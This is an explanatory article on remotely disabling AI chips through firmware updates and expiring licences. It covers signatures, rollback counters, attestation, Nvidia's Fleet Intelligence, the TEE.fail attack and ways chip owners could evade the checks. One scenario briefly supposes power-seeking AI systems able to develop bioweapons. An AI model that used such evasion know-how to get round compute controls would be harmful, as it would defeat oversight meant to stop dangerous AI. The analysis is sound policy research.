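# Remotely disabling AI chips and AI research code through mandatory software updates

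## What it means to disable AI chips or code by update

Large AI systems run on specialised processors in data centres. The companies and volunteer projects that make these processors and their software update them regularly. A disabling update stops a device or program from working, or restricts what it can do. Since 2024 a number of researchers, and more recently some members of the United States Congress, have proposed that governments should be able to stop AI chips, either by ordering such an update or by requiring chips that halt on their own when a permission expires. These mechanisms are usually called kill switches, a term that covers any means by which a party other than the user can stop a device or program. That party could be the manufacturer, a cloud company, a regulator or several governments jointly.

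Suppose that an authority wants a million AI chips to stop computing within a week. Most belong to a few cloud companies, which rent them out. Others are in data centres run by banks, universities and government laboratories, some with no internet connection. Several thousand disappeared after being sent through a reseller, and only their current holders know which country they are in. The authority has a list of serial numbers and a legal order, but it must still decide whom to send the order to, which depends on who can change the software each chip relies on.

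### The layers, and who can change them

An AI program reaches the chip through several layers of other people's software. From the bottom up:

| Layer | What it does | Who can issue a change | Who puts the change on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Carries out the calculations | Its designer, before manufacture | Nobody, once the chip has left the factory |
| Firmware | Low-level software on the device, which runs before and beneath the operating system | The chip maker | The operator of the machine |
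| Driver | Lets the operating system send work to the chip | Mainly the chip maker | The operator |
| Closed libraries, such as Nvidia's CUDA | Supply ready-made routines for calculating on the chip | The company that owns them | Whoever sets up the machine's software |
| Open libraries, such as PyTorch | Let researchers describe and train a model in a few lines of code | The project's maintainers, and anyone who makes their own copy | The user |
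| Cloud control plane | Starts, stops and limits customers' rented machines | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| Model | The trained AI system itself | Its developer, or anyone who holds a copy | Whoever runs it |

The two right-hand columns rarely list the same party. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips at issue, can write new firmware, but the data centre's operator decides when to install it, and an operator who expects the update to stop the machines has a strong reason not to install it. A cloud provider holds both powers over the machines it rents out, as does a developer over a model it serves from its own computers. The authority's easiest targets are therefore the chips in the big clouds, where a provider that obeys the order needs nobody else's help, while privately run machines and missing ones are the hardest to disable.

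The effect of an update also depends on which layer of the system it changes. If the maintainers of PyTorch published a release that blocked the training of large models, earlier releases would remain on computers around the world, and the project's open licence would let anyone publish a copy with the block removed. A firmware block is much harder to get around, because software can't run on a chip that the firmware has halted.

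### Signatures and update channels

A chip that accepted firmware from anybody would be easy to hijack, so makers attach a digital signature to each release. The maker generates two long, mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the signing key) and builds the other (the public key) into the device. To sign a file, the maker reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is entirely different if even one bit of the file changes. The maker then uses the signing key to compute a signature from the hash, and ships it with the file. The device recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Anyone with the public key can run this check, but there is no practical way to produce a signature that passes it without the signing key.

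Passing the signature check shows only that the holder of the signing key signed exactly this file. The check does not test whether the file benefits the chip's owner, so a disabling update signed by the maker passes just as a security patch does. A government that wants to disable chips already in use this way would therefore have to go through their maker or obtain the maker's key.

Two other features, both designed for ordinary security, make such an update hard to undo. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature at every start-up and refuses to run firmware that fails. Rollback protection uses a hardware counter that can only increase to block older firmware, including the last version without the restriction. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) concludes from Nvidia's public product brief that the H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has both features.

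An update reaches a machine through an update channel, which consists of the server that offers the new version, the notice that it exists, and the program that fetches and installs it. Phones install updates with little help from their owners, while data-centre administrators tend to try a release on a few machines before they schedule the rest. Software libraries are distributed separately, through package repositories, which are public servers such as PyPI from which programs fetch the code they depend on.

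### An order to stop, or a permission that runs out

There are two ways to make a chip that can be disabled remotely. In the command design, the chip works until a signed message switches it off. In the renewal design, the chip needs a signed, expiring licence to work, and it stops if the licence expires before a new one arrives. The literature often calls this scheme offline licensing.

The command and renewal designs behave differently when no message gets through. Whoever houses the chip also controls its connection, and can unplug the cable, filter incoming messages, or keep the machine in a shielded room that blocks radio signals. Under the command design, a chip that never receives the "off" message keeps computing, because it cannot distinguish a blocked order from one that was never sent. Better encryption does not help, and neither does sending the message more often. Engineers call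 this design fail-open because the system keeps running when it loses contact with its authority. Making the chip halt after some days without a message would fix this, but the result would be the renewal design, which is fail-closed because loss of contact stops the chip.

Renewal also gives owners a reason to deliver the licence, whereas they would have a reason to block a command to disable the chip. For chips with no network connection, Petrie proposes that owners collect the device numbers, send them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and load the licences they receive.

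How quickly the authority can stop chips by withholding licences depends on how long each licence lasts. Petrie's example licence gives one chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that is about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days of continuous running. If the authority stopped issuing these licences, all chips in constant use would halt within a week, provided that no owner had stored spare licences. With thirty-day licences renewed on staggered dates, fewer than a quarter would have stopped by then. But with short licences, a week-long failure of the authority's own systems would stop a million lawful chips.

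The example has a serious gap, though, because a chip that left the factory without a licence check runs without licences. Adding the check to chips already sold takes a firmware update, which the owner can decline, and an authority has to get this done before the week when it needs the licences. Petrie proposes requiring the update by regulation, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future chip exports. A smuggler has little to lose by refusing in any of these cases.

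### What the power would be for

Smuggling is the most immediate reason. American export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's founder, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. Under a licence scheme, a stolen chip would work only until its allowance ran out. To keep a smuggled chip working, somebody would have to file false applications for it, and a regulator who found chips missing at an inspection could stop renewing the licences for only those chips. A command sent by update would work poorly against smuggling, because the people holding smuggled chips are the least likely to download it. Petrie suggests that chip makers might even benefit if the mechanism let them sell to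 customers whom the export rules now exclude.

A different worry is a dangerous AI system. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory finds that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. Nobody would know in advance which chips would be used to build such systems, so regulators would have to withhold licences broadly, including from harmless users. Expiring licences suit this kind of discovery, where the danger lies in what developers will do over the coming months, but they are much less suited to an emergency already under way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reports on OpenAI's internal procedure for suspicious AI agents, under which staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. A licence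 with five days left could not stop a chip that quickly.

The most ambitious purpose is an agreed international halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, a regime that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. It mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second as a threshold for a group of linked chips. That threshold is roughly 100,000 H100 chips, so the million chips in the example would make about ten such groups. The proposed tools include expiring licences and hardware that would allow remote or automatic shutdown of groups above the threshold. The paper does not assume that the political will for such a regime exists.

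If it did exist, delivery would be less of a problem, because the governments concerned would have consented and could press owners in their own countries to comply. Trust would be a bigger problem, because a state seems unlikely to accept chips that stop when a rival government declines to sign a file. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore raises the possibility of requiring several parties to approve before chips run, and Petrie suggests that a fraction of the approved regulators, say two thirds, might have to sign each licence. Cryptographers call this threshold signing, in which a signature needs a set number of independent key holders.

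### Where the idea comes from

The proposals grew out of frustration with export controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on technical measures that might support its chip export rules. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report argued that the controls were weak on their own, and that widening them would hurt American firms and still be hard to enforce. It introduced the term "on-chip governance" for secure mechanisms built into chips, and raised the possibility that a change in export rules could be delivered as a software update.

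CNAS sketches a design that combines mandatory updates with operating licences. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would block the chip unless its firmware was current and, where the rules required a licence, that was current too. The firmware condition is the more radical. An owner can ordinarily ignore an update, but if the chip will not run without the latest version, the owner must accept whatever that version contains. CNAS points out that much of the technology is already in use. iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. However, commercial versions generally do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that the work needed to close that gap would take 18 months to four years.

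A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the broader case for acting on hardware. It argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy. Chips, however, are physical objects that sellers can withhold and regulators can count, large installations of them are hard to hide, and a small number of firms control key steps in making them. The paper lists "hardware-based remote enforcement" among the possible uses of these facts, along with a scheme that would require several parties to agree before a risky training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues say they differ widely on which of the listed mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and they count the concentration of power among the risks, so the paper is hard to cite as an endorsement of off-switches.

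Later proposals differ mainly in how much security they give up for earlier deployment. Petrie's 2024 design gives up resistance to physical attack so that existing chips might receive it by firmware update, perhaps within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through future chips. Each block would check separately for a current authorisation, so an attacker could not bypass the system by defeating a single one.

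### The position in December 2026

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025, says that its products have no kill switch and should not have one, because it would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company later said that no feature of its processors lets it or a remote actor disable them, according to a Reuters report relayed by Wccftech. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports where chips are, and the company describes the program that collects the data as read-only. Some overseas cloud providers will now have to use the software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

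These are the company's own assurances about the features its chips have now. They are compatible with Petrie's reading of the H100 documentation, which is that the chip appears to have the parts a licence check would need and that a firmware release could add the check. Petrie is less sure that the H100 has enough protected memory left to record used licences.

No law in force is known to require a kill switch in AI chips, whether controlled by the maker or a government. The bills before Congress mostly propose other measures. The Chip Security Act would require makers to track their chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Another bill, described by James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the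 shutdown of very expensive models, the top layer of the stack. The closest thing to a licence requirement is a bill that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce early in 2027, which would require chips to have a valid licence before they could run, as ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports.

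## How a disabling update reaches a chip, and how it fails to

A disabling update would follow the same route as a bug fix. The chip maker controls the start, and a security circuit on the device makes one check near the end. Almost everything in between happens inside the data centre when it suits the operator, who runs the machines and usually owns them.

| Step | Who acts | Can the operator refuse? |
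|---|---|---|
| Write the firmware and sign it | Chip maker | No |
| Publish it and tell customers | Chip maker or server manufacturer | No |
| Download it | Operator | Yes |
| Try it on a few machines and schedule the rest | Operator | Yes, by never scheduling them |
| Write it to the device's firmware memory and restart | Operator | Yes |
| Check the signature at start-up (secure boot) | Security circuit on the device | No |
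| Raise the rollback counter | Operator or the new firmware, depending on the design | In some designs |
| Report which version is running | The chip signs the report and the operator's software sends it | Yes |

### Secure boot and the rollback counter

An operator needs no skill to refuse an update, only to keep running the old release. That release also carries the maker's signature, so secure boot continues to accept it.

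According to the product brief that Petrie quotes, a component of Nvidia's H100 called the CEC carries out the secure-boot check and only then lets the GPU start. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of processor that does most AI work. The brief also lists key revocation, which lets the maker withdraw a signing key so that devices stop trusting it.

A chip's rollback counter determines whether an operator can undo an installed update. If a chip runs release 7 and release 8 is the disabling update, an operator who installs release 8 can return to release 7 while the counter stands at 7. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip permanently rejects release 7. In Petrie's design, the regulator would ask owners to raise the counter when they first install the new firmware, but an owner could install it without doing so. Petrie wants chips to report the counter's value so that a regulator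 can check it, but is unsure whether current chips include it in their reports.

The counter has another weakness, which helps operators who delay updating. A chip accepts any signed release whose number is not below its counter. If release 9 contains a flaw that lets users escape the restriction, and release 10 repairs it, a chip whose counter is still at 7 can load release 9 at any later time and stay on it. Petrie proposes that the maker test every release thoroughly before publishing it, and have owners raise the counter again whenever a repair comes out.

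All of this assumes that someone has offered the operator the update. Nvidia sells most of its chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell those. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports Jensen Huang's testimony that the company has very little visibility beyond its direct customers. Even when Nvidia knows a system was diverted, it provides no "service or support" for it, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

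That policy makes sense as a punishment, but it makes a disabling update harder to deliver. Operators accept updates they dislike because the same file also repairs faults or improves performance. If a company gives smugglers no repairs, it has nothing to bundle the restriction with.

### Drivers, management controllers and an earlier restriction

The maker could put the restriction in the driver instead of the firmware. Drivers are easier to replace, for the operator as well as the maker. A driver is an ordinary program on the server's main processor, where the operator has administrator rights, and the rollback counter protects only the chip's firmware. The operator can therefore reinstall the old driver. The maker might find out, because the chip's signed reports identify the driver as well as the firmware, but detection alone would not stop the machine from running.

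Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off or install firmware, even when the operating system has crashed, so the operator already has a kill switch of sorts. However, the controller's software usually comes from the server manufacturer, and careful administrators keep the controller on an internal network that outsiders cannot reach. An authority that wanted to use it would have to give orders to server manufacturers too, and would still need the operator to grant access.

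Operators do not all run the newest software. According to its installation guide, Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, accepts data-centre drivers from version 510 onward. Nvidia also promotes the service as a way to check that drivers and firmware are consistent across a fleet, which operators would have little need to do if every machine updated itself. This evidence about how quickly updates spread is indirect, but it suggests that an order to stop a million chips within a week would require much faster and more uniform updating than operators now manage.

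In 2021 Nvidia introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining on its own products, and Petrie cites them in estimating how hard licensing firmware would be to write. Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler because it can halt everything, while a mining limit has to distinguish mining from other work. The estimate is roughly three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, though the chips' internal details are not public.

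The comparison applies only to writing the code, which owners would still have to install. It also suggests that partial restrictions are riskier than complete ones. An update that blocks only large training runs has to detect them, and users can try to disguise them as other work. Disguising a run would not help if the update stopped all calculations on the chip.

### Checking that the update is in place

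An authority that sent out a disabling update would want better evidence than the operator's word that a chip had installed it. Remote attestation provides this evidence as a report that the chip signs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes how each GPU leaves the factory with its own secret key fused into the hardware and a certificate that identifies it as a genuine Nvidia product. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware (in effect, hashes of the code) to derive a second key, the attestation key.

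To check a chip, a verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key. The verifier then checks that the certificates trace back to Nvidia and that nobody has revoked them. Finally, it compares each measurement with the value Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware or driver. Altered firmware fails because its measurements differ, and an old report fails because it contains the wrong nonce.

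Knowing a chip's current firmware version is not enough to confirm that a disabling update will stay in place, because the operator can return to the old firmware as soon as the chip has sent its report if the anti-rollback counter has not risen. A chip that has stopped completely cannot sign anything, so from outside it looks the same as a chip whose operator has unplugged the network cable. The update would therefore have to leave the chip able to sign reports while refusing all other work.

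Attestation also depends on keys staying secret inside machines that the operator can open. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack on that secrecy. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the person running the machine. Cloud customers use TEEs so they don't have to trust the provider's staff.

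*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Its second-hand parts cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same output. The team used these repetitions to recover a key that Intel processors use to sign reports showing they can be trusted. The key came from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With it, the team could sign false reports on any processor, so the cost of the attack does not grow with the number of machines.

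The experiment's result for Nvidia's chips was more limited. The team passed Nvidia's check without needing to extract a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own while running their work with no protection. A nonce offers little defence, since an attacker can forward the challenge to the other computer and send back the answer.

The effect of this attack on a disabling update depends on what the authority asks for. If it asks only for a valid report from some Nvidia GPU with the right firmware, a borrowed report is enough. If it demands a fresh report from each device on a list, a borrowed report can't replace the one due from the operator's own chip, because it carries the identity of the chip that signed it. The attack does more damage to the use of reports to establish location. A valid report still shows that a certain GPU exists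 and runs certain firmware, but the verifier cannot be sure which computer or country it is in.

A fix seems unlikely for machines already in use. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors by update, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against them, because the attacker needs physical access to the server. A cloud customer can accept this, since the provider's building is guarded. But an authority trying to disable chips would be relying on reports from operators who control the building and therefore have that access.

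Since the disclosure, some users of TEEs now check that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre before they trust its reports. That works for a business choosing a supplier, but an authority looking for chips in unknown places would already have to know where they are.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has its own service for collecting such reports, which it announced in December 2025 as opt-in software for monitoring fleets of GPUs and made generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer creates an enrolment token, which is an expiring code, and runs a command that connects the machine to Nvidia. A small open-source program, called an agent, then sends temperatures, power use, errors and software versions to Nvidia's cloud service. In offline mode, the agent writes the data to files on the customer's machine instead.

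On newer chips the service also performs attestation. Once a day, or on request, it collects signed measurements from the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, which includes the H100. Fleet Intelligence therefore could not confirm an update on the H100, Petrie's example of a chip that might receive licensing firmware. The hardware itself can sign reports, since *EnclaveX* describes Hopper GPUs doing so in a protected mode called confidential computing. TEE.fail attacked deployments that use this mode, but its experiments did not test machines outside it, which are the ones Fleet Intelligence checks.

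In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring the service for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to be official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", smaller providers that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States. The purpose, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency.

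According to the announcement, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a lot for a service half a year after its general release, but Nvidia says its own cloud operation alone runs hundreds of thousands. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company did not say when the new requirement would start or how locations would be checked during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has also not disclosed what happens to a provider that does not comply.

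Fleet Intelligence would be a poor kill switch for Nvidia, chiefly because its agent is read-only and cannot send instructions to the chip. The system is also fail-open, meaning that if a customer removes the agent, Nvidia can no longer monitor the machine but the machine keeps working. A later version of the agent could in principle do more than read, but the customer would have to install it, and anyone could inspect the change because the code is public. Nvidia's practical leverage is that it can withhold future chips from a provider that stops reporting.

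The service could still help an authority identify missing chips. American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica might pass a visual inspection, but it could not sign a report because it has no fused key. The authority could compare signed reports with sales records to find the serial numbers of chips that had not reported, but it could not switch those chips off.

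### How many chips would stop

Together, these obstacles limit the number of chips disabled to *N* × *r* × *i* × *k*, where *N* is the total number of chips, *r* is the share the maker can reach, *i* is the share of reachable chips whose operators install the update, and *k* is the share of updated chips on which the update stays in force.

If the maker can reach 90% of a million chips, operators install the update on 80% of those, and it stays in place on 95% of those, the update stops 684,000 chips (1,000,000 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95), or 68.4%, and leaves 316,000 running. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has tried this on data-centre chips. Of the 316,000, 100,000 were never offered the update, 180,000 were offered it but did not install it, and 36,000 installed it and later escaped. If these chips were H100s and somebody gathered them in a few places, they would make about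 three groups at the threshold that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for their pause regime.

Installation is the largest source of loss even in this neutral version. Perfect installation would stop another 171,000 chips, compared with 76,000 for perfect reach and 36,000 for perfect retention. The installation rate can also change sharply, because a few large operators each decide for very many chips. If a single cloud company with 200,000 of the reachable chips refused, the rate would fall by 22 percentage points.

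But the calculation assumes that chance decides which chips escape, when operators can avoid the update deliberately. Coverage can therefore be high even if the order stops none of the chips it is aimed at. Suppose that 50,000 of the million chips belong to the order's targets. At the average of 68.4%, 34,200 of these would stop. But the total would be the same if 684,000 of the other 950,000 stopped and none of the 50,000 did.

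More realistically for this group, suppose the maker can reach 90% of the 50,000 chips, which is generous for smuggled chips, the holders install the update on 2% of those, perhaps by mistake, and half of the updated chips keep it. Then 450 chips would stop. Raising reach alone to 100% would increase that to 500, and raising retention alone to 100% would increase it to 900. Raising installation alone to the 80% assumed for ordinary owners would increase it to 18,000. Better tracking and tamper resistance therefore achieve little when holders can decline the update without penalty.

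Changing that decision for chips already sold means either making refusal expensive or finding a law that compels installation. Unsold chips are easier to restrict, because the maker can load restrictive firmware at the factory and raise the counter before shipping, as Petrie proposes. Every chip would then start with the restriction, including those that smugglers later acquire. If tampering defeated the restriction on half of the 50,000 chips in the example, the other 25,000 would still stop. But the restriction must be able to halt a chip without a further update, as an expiring licence can, because a smuggler could refuse that update too.

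## Chips that stop unless their licence is renewed

Petrie's 2024 firmware design is the most detailed public plan for adding a licence check to existing chips. Petrie kept the design as small as possible so that a chip maker could release it quickly.

### The licence and the loop

Each licence is a small file for one chip. It contains the chip's device ID, a licence ID, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file, and the firmware contains the matching public key.

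After secure boot, the firmware works through a loop:

1. At start-up, or when the last allowance runs out, the chip searches its memory for a usable licence. The device ID must match the chip's own, the licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a reasonable number (a negative one would fail), and the signature must be genuine.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computing until the owner supplies it.
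3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence ID and adds the allowance to its meter. It then works normally.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Suppose a chip has used licences up to number 41, and its owner has loaded numbers 42 and 43, each allowing 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The chip records 42 and runs for 6.8 days, or 6.6 days at a slightly faster 1.75 billion cycles a second. It then records 43, runs for the same length of time, and stops. Loading 42 again has no effect, because the chip only accepts a number higher than the last one it recorded. If the owner had loaded 43 first, 42 would not have worked for the same reason.

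None of this needs a network connection, and a law-abiding owner could automate most of it. The main nuisance is power loss, because switching the chip off erases the rest of the current licence. If the power fails two days into a 6.8-day licence, the owner loses the remaining 4.8 days and needs another licence to start again. Saving the remaining time would require more than a counter that only goes up, because the chip would need permanent memory that it can rewrite and the owner cannot.

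The design also splits control of the kill switch between the regulator and the maker, so the regulator depends on the maker's honesty and security as well as its own. The regulator decides which chips get licences, but the maker signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The maker could therefore release a version with a different key or no licence check. Petrie treats theft of either party's signing key as a threat, and adds that an attacker might get one of the maker's employees to introduce a back door.

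### Could an H100 run it?

Petrie lists five hardware features that the firmware either needs or would benefit from. The public evidence that Nvidia's H100 has them is uneven:

| Feature | What it guards against | Importance (Petrie's rating) | Public evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Altered firmware, or older firmware with no licence check | High | The product brief lists both |
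| Permanent memory that the owner cannot easily change | Using a licence twice, or on another chip | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start-up | Rollback protection implies some; the free space is unknown |
| Signed reports of the rollback counter and of licence use | A return to old firmware; hoarded licences | Medium | The chip can sign reports, but licence use would be a new entry |
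| Several separate usage meters | Tampering with one meter | Medium | The chip has counters for operations, data transfers and power |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging | Physical changes to the chip | Medium | None cited |

The entry on counters comes from a RAND assessment summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, doubts that the counters would make secure meters, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them.

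Petrie, who designed the scheme, guessed that writing the firmware would take three to six months and that getting it onto new and already sold chips would take twelve months at best. Those twelve months ended in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a prototype or an independent test since, although Petrie had asked for outside auditors and a bounty for researchers who found flaws.

The lack of a test is weak evidence against the design, because only Nvidia could sign the code, and Nvidia opposes kill switches of any kind. An outsider could demonstrate the licence-renewal loop on another device but not on an H100.

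Ansari's review grades 20 hardware mechanisms from public documents, without testing any. It grades off-switches built into the hardware "requires R&D", the third of four grades, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Licence checks that build on the security features of today's commercial chips get a better grade, near-term, as long as they don't have to withstand a hostile state that possesses the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats the view that enforcement mechanisms are mostly policy proposals that nobody could yet build from, but it takes this from earlier reviews, so it is hardly independent evidence.

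Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. Intel's customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). This shows that a large maker can sell processors with a licence lock and manage the licensing. It is much weaker evidence that such a lock would withstand attacks, because a company that wants Intel's extra functions can pay for them instead of breaking the lock, while a smuggler cannot get a licence honestly.

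### How long the chips would keep running

Petrie would prefer to record used licences in eFuses, the kind of memory that holds the rollback counter. These are tiny links that the chip can burn out but nobody can restore, so the count never falls. Each licence would use up one fuse. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses, and that number limits how short the licences can be.

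If a chip has 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years (1,825 days), each licence must last at least 18.25 days. The 6.8-day licence in Petrie's example would need about 268 fuses. A chip with ten fuses would need six-month licences.

Restarts make the shortage worse because the chip needs a new licence after each one. Suppose an operator restarts a chip once a month. An 18-day licence runs out, the chip begins a second one, and the restart wipes the remainder about twelve days later. At two fuses a month, the chip uses up its 100 fuses after 50 months, ten months short of its expected life, and can never accept another licence. Licences of 31 days, timed to match the restarts, would use only 60 fuses, but an authority that wanted to stop the chips would have to wait almost two weeks longer.

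Spare licences can delay a shutdown further. A licence that allows a set number of clock cycles has no expiry date, so an owner can save one this year and use it next year. If each licence lasts *L* days and every owner holds *s* spares per chip, the first chips stop *s* × *L* days after the authority stops issuing licences, and the last stop after (*s* + 1) × *L* days. The table assumes constant use and evenly spread renewal dates.

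| Licence length | Spares per chip | Fuses used in five years | Chips stopped after 7 days | Chips stopped after 30 days | Last chip stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 days | 0 | 268 | 100% | 100% | 6.8 days |
| 6.8 days | 4 | 268 | 0% | 41% | 34 days |
| 18.25 days | 0 | 100 | 38% | 100% | 18 days |
| 18.25 days | 1 | 100 | 0% | 64% | 37 days |
| 18.25 days | 4 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 91 days |
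| 182.5 days | 0 | 10 | 4% | 16% | 183 days |

An owner with four spare 18-day licences could keep running its chips for up to three months after the regulator had decided to stop everyone. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving a signed report that the chip has used its earlier ones. The regulator could then control how many spares owners hold. It would probably allow some, because spares also keep lawful chips running if the licensing office breaks down.

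A licence with an end date would prevent hoarding altogether. RAND considered metering clock time, among other quantities, according to O'Gara and colleagues. But an end date works only if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot stop or set back, and an owner who controls the power supply may be able to stop it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on a more ambitious design, therefore proposes protecting the clock with tamper detection.

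For chips without spare secure memory, Petrie suggests a different exchange. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs that request. The chip needs no record of past licences because an old licence never matches a new request, which also leaves owners with little to stockpile. But every restart then depends on a prompt reply from the regulator. After a power cut, a data centre with 50,000 chips would send 50,000 requests as soon as power returned.

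### Evasion by chip owners

An owner who wants to compute without permission can try to make a chip accept a licence it should reject, most obviously by reusing one licence or sharing it among thousands of chips. Petrie gives priority to blocking these attacks, because they cost almost nothing to repeat on each additional chip. A device ID that is very hard to change prevents sharing, and the permanent record of used licences prevents reuse. That record has to be in memory that cannot be returned to an earlier state. A signature on the record would prevent crude forgery, but an owner might still restore an earlier copy with its genuine signature.

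The owner can also tamper with the check rather than the licences. If the meter reads too low, a licence lasts longer than it should. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree, although an honest owner with a faulty meter would then lose the licence too. The firmware would also have to check the meter during operations that the chip performs constantly and that are hard to switch off. Petrie proposes no specific defence against an owner who disables the halting mechanism itself, saying only that it will depend on the implementation. This is the least developed part of the design, and completing it would require internal details that Nvidia has not published.

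A weakness matters more when it costs little to reuse. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who reviewed the RAND and CNAS proposals, argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Software attacks fall far short of this standard because a flaw has to be found only once. Suppose that finding a flaw in the licensing firmware costs $5 million and using it costs $10 a chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips then costs $510 each, and unlocking 100,000 costs $60 each. If every chip instead needed $2,000 of laboratory work, the cost per chip would stay at $2,000 however many were unlocked.

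Rohlf concludes that a mechanism must be close to perfect to have lasting value, partly because fixes are hard to deliver when the attacker has the device. CNAS had cited iPhone security as an encouraging example, but Rohlf replies that anyone trying to defeat an export-control regime would invest far more than people who want to unlock their phones. This seems right about states, but less so about the companies that own most AI chips.

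Firmware licensing might well be enough to make a cloud company comply, because a company with contracts and a reputation to protect would spend little on evasion and would fear discovery. A smuggling network would spend more, but it still needs secrecy and has to unlock thousands of chips to make money. A government that has openly rejected the rules can assign a national laboratory to defeating the licensing and need not hide the result. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a similar classification of adversaries from CNAS, and think much of the value of these mechanisms lies in settings where legal remedies can't be trusted. The firmware version is weakest in those same settings.

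Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat the firmware, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The equipment may get cheaper, since the TEE.fail researchers cut the price of theirs more than a hundredfold. Their attack did not involve a licence check, so it does not break Petrie's design, but it is a reason to distrust any defence that relies on tools being expensive.

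### Ten thousand switches on one chip

Petrie's second design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is slower to deploy than a firmware update but much more resistant to physical attack. It is meant mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars and skilled hardware engineers from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Defending against a state that has the chips is more ambitious.

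Each of the chip's thousands of security blocks does a minor but essential job. One might route packets of data, sending them left if the first digit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. Each block works only while its allowance is above zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and each operation uses up one unit of it.

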